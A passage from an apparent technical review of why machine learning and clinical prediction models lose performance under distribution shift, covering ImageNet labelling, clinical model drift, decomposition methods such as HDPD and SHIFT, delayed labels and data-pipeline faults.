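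Models also learn patterns specific to one labelling process. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new annotations for the original test images and found that recent models predicted them better than ImageNet's own labels did. It also found that some of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from overfitting to quirks of its labelling. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used human studies to examine how ImageNet was built, and found that choices in its design introduced biases that the best models exploit. A model that relies on such quirks will lose accuracy on a target whose annotators work differently, even if the images are the same.

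Such a loss arises only if the label noise or the labelling rule differs between source and target. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of images correctly in both. If 5% of the labels are wrong in both, its measured accuracy is about 85.5% in each, so there is no loss. If 10% are wrong in the target instead, measured accuracy there is about 81%, and the loss of 4.5 points is due to concept shift.

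Annotators' criteria may have differed slightly even in the replication, which copied the original instructions. Engstrom and colleagues point out that such criteria can drift over several years. The original images passed both the criteria used when ImageNet was built and those used when Recht and colleagues showed them to annotators again, while the new images passed only the later criteria. This could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but Engstrom and colleagues say the effect is difficult to measure.

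All these examples come from one dataset, ImageNet, whose classes include 118 breeds of dog and pairs as close as "lakeshore" and "seashore". Annotators have less room to disagree when there are a few clearly different classes. A team can test for a changed labelling rule in any dataset by having the same people relabel source and target images with the same instructions. Shankar and colleagues did this for ImageNet with a 400-page guide, and their models still lost 5 to 8 points, so different labelling rules are an unlikely cause of that loss.

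## Clinical models and monitoring in use

Doctors use risk models to decide whom to test, treat or keep in hospital, and many hospitals rely on a model fitted elsewhere or years earlier. Medical statisticians therefore had to explain losses of performance well before machine learning researchers built tools such as DISDE. The statisticians distinguish changes in case mix (which patients a hospital sees), the event rate (the share of those patients who have the outcome) and predictor effects (how strongly characteristics such as age are associated with the outcome).

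*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates patients with a logistic model, in which the log-odds of the event are $\beta_0+\beta_1x$. It varies the case mix through the average of $x$, the event rate through $\beta_0$ and the predictor effect through $\beta_1$. Only the change in case mix is covariate shift, since changing either coefficient changes $p(y\mid x)$ and is therefore concept shift. The name "event rate" can mislead, because the share of patients with the event also changes when the case mix or the predictor effect does.

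The distinction matters when repairing a model. When all three changed in the simulation, correcting only $\beta_0$ left a calibration slope of about 0.75. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too extreme. Rescaling the log-odds as well brought the typical slope to between 0.95 and 1.

### Separating case mix from wrong coefficients

Clinical studies usually report the c-statistic, or AUC, which depends on how much patients differ in risk, even when the model predicts every patient's risk correctly. If half of the source patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, such a model has a c-statistic of 0.74. If the higher-risk group makes up 90% of the target patients, the c-statistic drops to 0.57, because most pairs of patients now have the same predicted risk.

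In 2010 Vergouwe and colleagues proposed benchmark values to separate this effect from incorrect coefficients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) describes two. One is the model-based c-statistic, the value to expect among the new patients if the model's risks $\pi_i$ were correct:

$$c_{\text{mb}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\pi_i(1-\pi_j)\,\big[\mathbf 1(\pi_i>\pi_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf 1(\pi_i=\pi_j)\big]}{\sum_{i\ne j}\pi_i(1-\pi_j)}.$$

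Calculating $c_{\text{mb}}$ requires no outcomes from the target. The drop from the source value to $c_{\text{mb}}$ is due to case mix, and the drop from $c_{\text{mb}}$ to the observed value is due to errors in the predicted risks. If the observed value in the example were 0.55, case mix would account for 0.17 of the 0.19 lost.

This is the usual split in which $p(x)$ changes first, except that it uses the model's predicted risks in place of the source labelling. This makes it easy to compute, but the result depends on the model. If overfitting made the predicted risks too extreme, $c_{\text{mb}}$ is too high, and a flaw the model had from the start looks like a change in predictor effects.

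The other benchmark is the model's c-statistic after refitting to the new patients. If it is well above the observed c-statistic, new coefficients would help. If both are low, the same predictors cannot separate these patients well.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe an external test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data, rising to 0.68 after adjustment for patient characteristics. They conclude that more homogeneous patients explain about a third of the drop. That share is correct if 0.68 is the c-statistic the models would have with the new outcomes and patients as varied as those in the development data. If 0.68 were a model-based c-statistic, case mix would explain two thirds of the drop.

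Debray and colleagues published a broader framework in 2015, whose first step is to measure how different the two samples are. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* applies it by fitting a "membership model" that predicts which sample a patient came from. A c-statistic near 0.5 means the samples are similar, so testing the prediction model on the second sample mostly checks reproducibility. A high value means the samples differ, so the test shows whether the prediction model transfers to a different population.

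The membership model resembles DISDE's domain classifier, but its inputs include the outcome. It can therefore distinguish the samples even if only the outcomes have changed, so a high c-statistic does not by itself show a change in case mix.

A clinical model's predictions don't necessarily get worse when the patients differ. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) reports that Debray and colleagues tested a model for deep vein thrombosis in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Case mix and prevalence varied across the studies, but the ratio of expected to observed cases averaged 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32.

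### Kidney injury and heart surgery over ten years

Davis and colleagues tracked all three changes over time in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They fitted models on 2003 admissions to predict kidney injury during the hospital stay, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the c-statistic stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Meanwhile, the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients became older, took more medications and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes.

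This problem would not have shown up in accuracy. A model that never predicts kidney injury would be right for 92.3% of patients at the start and 93.8% at the end, because the event rate fell. Over the same period, a doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compares seven regression and machine learning methods for predicting kidney injury and for predicting death within 30 days of admission. It links the models' growing overestimates of risk to falling event rates. The kidney injury models also diverged at the same time as predictor effects changed. Changes in case mix harmed the mortality models based on random forests, neural networks and one kind of penalised regression less than those based on the other regression methods.

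One likely reason is that a simple model depends more on the source's case mix, like a straight line fitted to curved data. But that doesn't explain why the penalised regression also held up. The thesis links trends within one health system, and those links don't show how much of the drift each change caused.

A model of deaths after heart surgery allows a rough division. Researchers applied EuroSCORE to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, and Van Calster and colleagues give these figures:

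| | Start | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The formula did not change, so the predicted risk must have risen because patients' recorded characteristics changed. At the start, EuroSCORE already predicted 1.37 times as many deaths as occurred. Dividing its final prediction by 1.37 gives 5.6%, the share of patients who would have died if only the case mix had changed. By this estimate, case mix raised mortality by 1.5 points, and a lower risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics reduced it by 2.8. Better anaesthesia and surgery could explain both changes, since they save lives and may also make surgeons willing to operate on sicker patients. More thorough recording of risk factors would change the figures in the same way.

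Predictor effects can also change without much loss of performance. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) examined a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020 and found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras. But a model fitted to earlier patients ranked later patients' risk well and mainly needed a new intercept, because the changes partly offset each other. The number of changed coefficients is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model has lost.

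### From general patients to heart-failure patients

Singh and colleagues applied HDPD, their hierarchical decomposition, to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained the model on 18,873 patients at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, then tested it on 3,750 other general patients and 3,750 heart-failure patients. Its accuracy was 70% on the first group and 53% on the second. Using HDPD, they attributed the loss mainly to covariate shift.

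The average of nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups, so simple tests for change did not narrow down the cause. HDPD gave high scores to only two of the 16 diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible. Substance use is a major cause of heart failure there, and over 80% of the heart-failure patients report current or past use.

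The estimates were too imprecise to determine which of the two diagnoses mattered more. Singh and colleagues used 80% of the records to fit auxiliary models, which left 750 patients per group for the estimates. That is enough to measure the total loss to within about five points, but the scores for individual variables are much less precise.

The choice of target may also have favoured covariate shift. If the general patients include people with heart failure, and the model's inputs record heart failure, selecting those people changes only $p(x)$, as in the census experiment that selected people by age.

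### Looking for the patients who lose most

An average can hide a serious problem. If a tenth of patients lose 20 points of accuracy and nobody else loses any, the total loss is only two points. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, called SHIFT, looks for such subgroups. The loss in a subgroup $A$ divides as before:

$$L_A=\big(E_P[a_P\mid A]-E_Q[a_P\mid A]\big)+E_Q[a_P-a_Q\mid A].$$

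The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, such as 5% of patients, and the largest tolerable loss. SHIFT then tests each part separately. It uses some of the data to find a subgroup that seems to exceed the tolerance, and the rest to check whether it does. This takes less data than estimating every part precisely, because each test only has to give a yes or no answer.

If the answer is yes, a second set of tests checks whether a shift in one variable, or a small group of variables, could explain the loss. A candidate stays on the list of possible explanations unless the data rule it out. In large samples, the list includes the true explanation at least 95% of the time, provided it was among the candidates. But a small sample rules out little, so a long list may only mean that there were too few patients.

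In one application, another readmission model was trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that SHIFT flagged for covariate shift. This subgroup made up 41.8% of patients at the safety-net hospital, and it accounts for the entire loss if it was equally common at both hospitals.

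The number of emergency department visits was the top explanation for both covariate and concept shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently, which can produce both kinds of shift. For example, if one hospital counts visits over a year and the other over six months, the second records lower numbers, and a patient with two recorded visits there is probably sicker than a patient with two at the first. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. This is better evidence than the attribution alone because they changed the suspected cause and repeated the test.

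SHIFT also covered the health insurance task for Nebraska and Louisiana. It found that demographic variables could explain the losses, whereas HDPD singled out income. These results do not necessarily conflict, because HDPD used age, sex and race as baseline variables and so could not have identified them. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using demographics, gave an AUC of 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining it for everyone, though the confidence intervals overlap.

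### Scanners and annotators

In medical imaging, both the scanner and the person who draws the labels can change. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extends the Shapley method of Zhang and colleagues to models that outline brain lesions in multiple sclerosis. The extended method has one factor for how scanners produce the images (covariate shift) and another for how annotators label them (concept shift).

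Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with labels from seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's labels and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 100% when the model's outline and the annotator's match exactly and 0% when they don't overlap. The table gives the average contribution of each factor in Dice points, with its spread.

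| What changed | Annotation part | Image acquisition part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

The intended change accounts for the larger part both times, which is encouraging. But every spread is larger than its average, so the attribution for a single pair could easily be wrong. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the 1.6 points arose because annotators labelled different patients or changed their habits over time. If all the annotators labelled the same scans, the true acquisition part would be zero, and the 1.6 points would be an error of the method.

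The method also has to estimate density ratios for whole brain scans from very few patients. Poor overlap could make concept shift look small, as with the tissue images. Gordaliza and colleagues leave for future work a test on synthetic data, where the correct answer is known.

### When outcomes arrive late or only for some cases

All these studies had outcomes for both groups, but a team monitoring a model in use often doesn't. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, and of a loan default only months after making the loan. Until then the team sees only inputs, and it cannot estimate the accuracy loss from them without an assumption about the shift.

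The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. Loans that default or are repaid early have known outcomes long before the others, so accuracy on last year's resolved loans may differ from accuracy on all of last year's loans.

Some labels never arrive. Suppose a hospital takes biopsies only from the 20% of patients whom a model flags for cancer. If the share of unflagged patients who have cancer rises from 5% to 15%, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, but the biopsy results don't show it. Biopsies from a random 200 of the unflagged patients would be enough to detect the change, but doctors may have good reasons not to take them. A bank can more easily investigate a random sample of the payments that its fraud model doesn't flag.

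A useful model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, half of the flagged patients and 5% of the rest would have a heart attack, so the model's accuracy would be 86%. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their heart attacks. The model is now right about only 50 of the 200, and its measured accuracy falls to 81%.

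A decomposition would correctly show a concept loss of five points, since fewer patients with the same inputs now have heart attacks. But retraining on these outcomes could do harm. The new model would predict a risk of only 25% for the flagged patients, and doctors who relied on it might stop the treatment that made the risk so low. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened to these patients without treatment.

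### Population change or a broken pipeline

A model's inputs can change because people have changed or because the recording software has failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If customers listen less, more of them will cancel. A database error that sets the listening time of active customers to zero produces similar inputs, but no more customers will cancel than before.

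Let $x$ be the true input and $x^*$ the recorded one. The recording error changes $p(y\mid x^*)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$, because a recorded zero can now belong to an active customer. This change looks like concept shift, but the customers behave as they did before, and the remedy is to fix the database.

Common methods for estimating performance each assume one of these causes. Reweighting treats every change as a change in the population. An optimal transport method assumes that the recorded values moved while each customer's outcome stayed the same. Leest and colleagues tested both on the F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When only behaviour changed, reweighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When only the database failed, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. When both happened, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, both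 larger than the 0.06 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

Their own method takes extra information from the pipeline, such as which database lookups failed or how old the stored values are. It works in three steps:

1. Reproduce the known faults on labelled source data, for instance by deleting the same share of values.
2. Reweight these data to match the target on variables that the faults did not touch.
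3. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the source labels.

Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much performance the team would regain by repairing it.

Leest and colleagues introduced faults into 12 datasets from TableShift and into multi-period data on subscriptions, taxi rides and loans. The table shows how far, on average, each estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points.

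| Data and fault | Assume no change | Reweighting only | Optimal transport | Faults and population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TableShift, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Subscriptions, outdated values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Loans, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The combined method was the most accurate in nearly all settings, but when the loan data had missing values, it was worse for the F1 score than assuming no change. In most of these experiments, it was told exactly which faults had occurred. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, its errors grew as it was told about fewer of them.

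A simulated 12-week deployment on the subscription data, with labels arriving after 37 days, shows how a team might use the method. In week 6, a lookup of customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. An incorrect mapping of payment methods did more damage. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the most valuable repair, but a version of the method that ignored population change wrongly estimated that it would cause a slight loss.

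The method also missed the sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Step 2 assumes that customers who match on the unaffected variables behave as they did in the source, so it cannot reproduce a change in that behaviour. The team could have captured such a change only by waiting for the labels.

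### What field data leave mixed together

Studies of real hospitals find causes of shift that few people would think to build into an experiment, such as two ways of counting emergency visits. Many come from how staff record and order things. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. The clinicians disagreed about what counts as hormonal therapy, so data from two of them could show a covariate shift even if their patients were the same.

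Another of their examples is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner and order priority, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Such a model could fail at a hospital that assigns its scanners differently, even if the patients are the same.

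Data from one hospital before a change and another after it cannot separate such causes, because patients, treatment and recording usually all differ at once. Sometimes a team can change one of them alone, by correcting an extraction rule or asking the same annotators to label both sets of scans. This is impossible for EuroSCORE, because nobody can operate on the patients of 2011 with the methods of 2001. Observed mortality at the end of the period was 2.8 percentage points below the 5.6% expected from case mix alone. This gap could reflect better surgery, more thorough recording of risk factors, or both.
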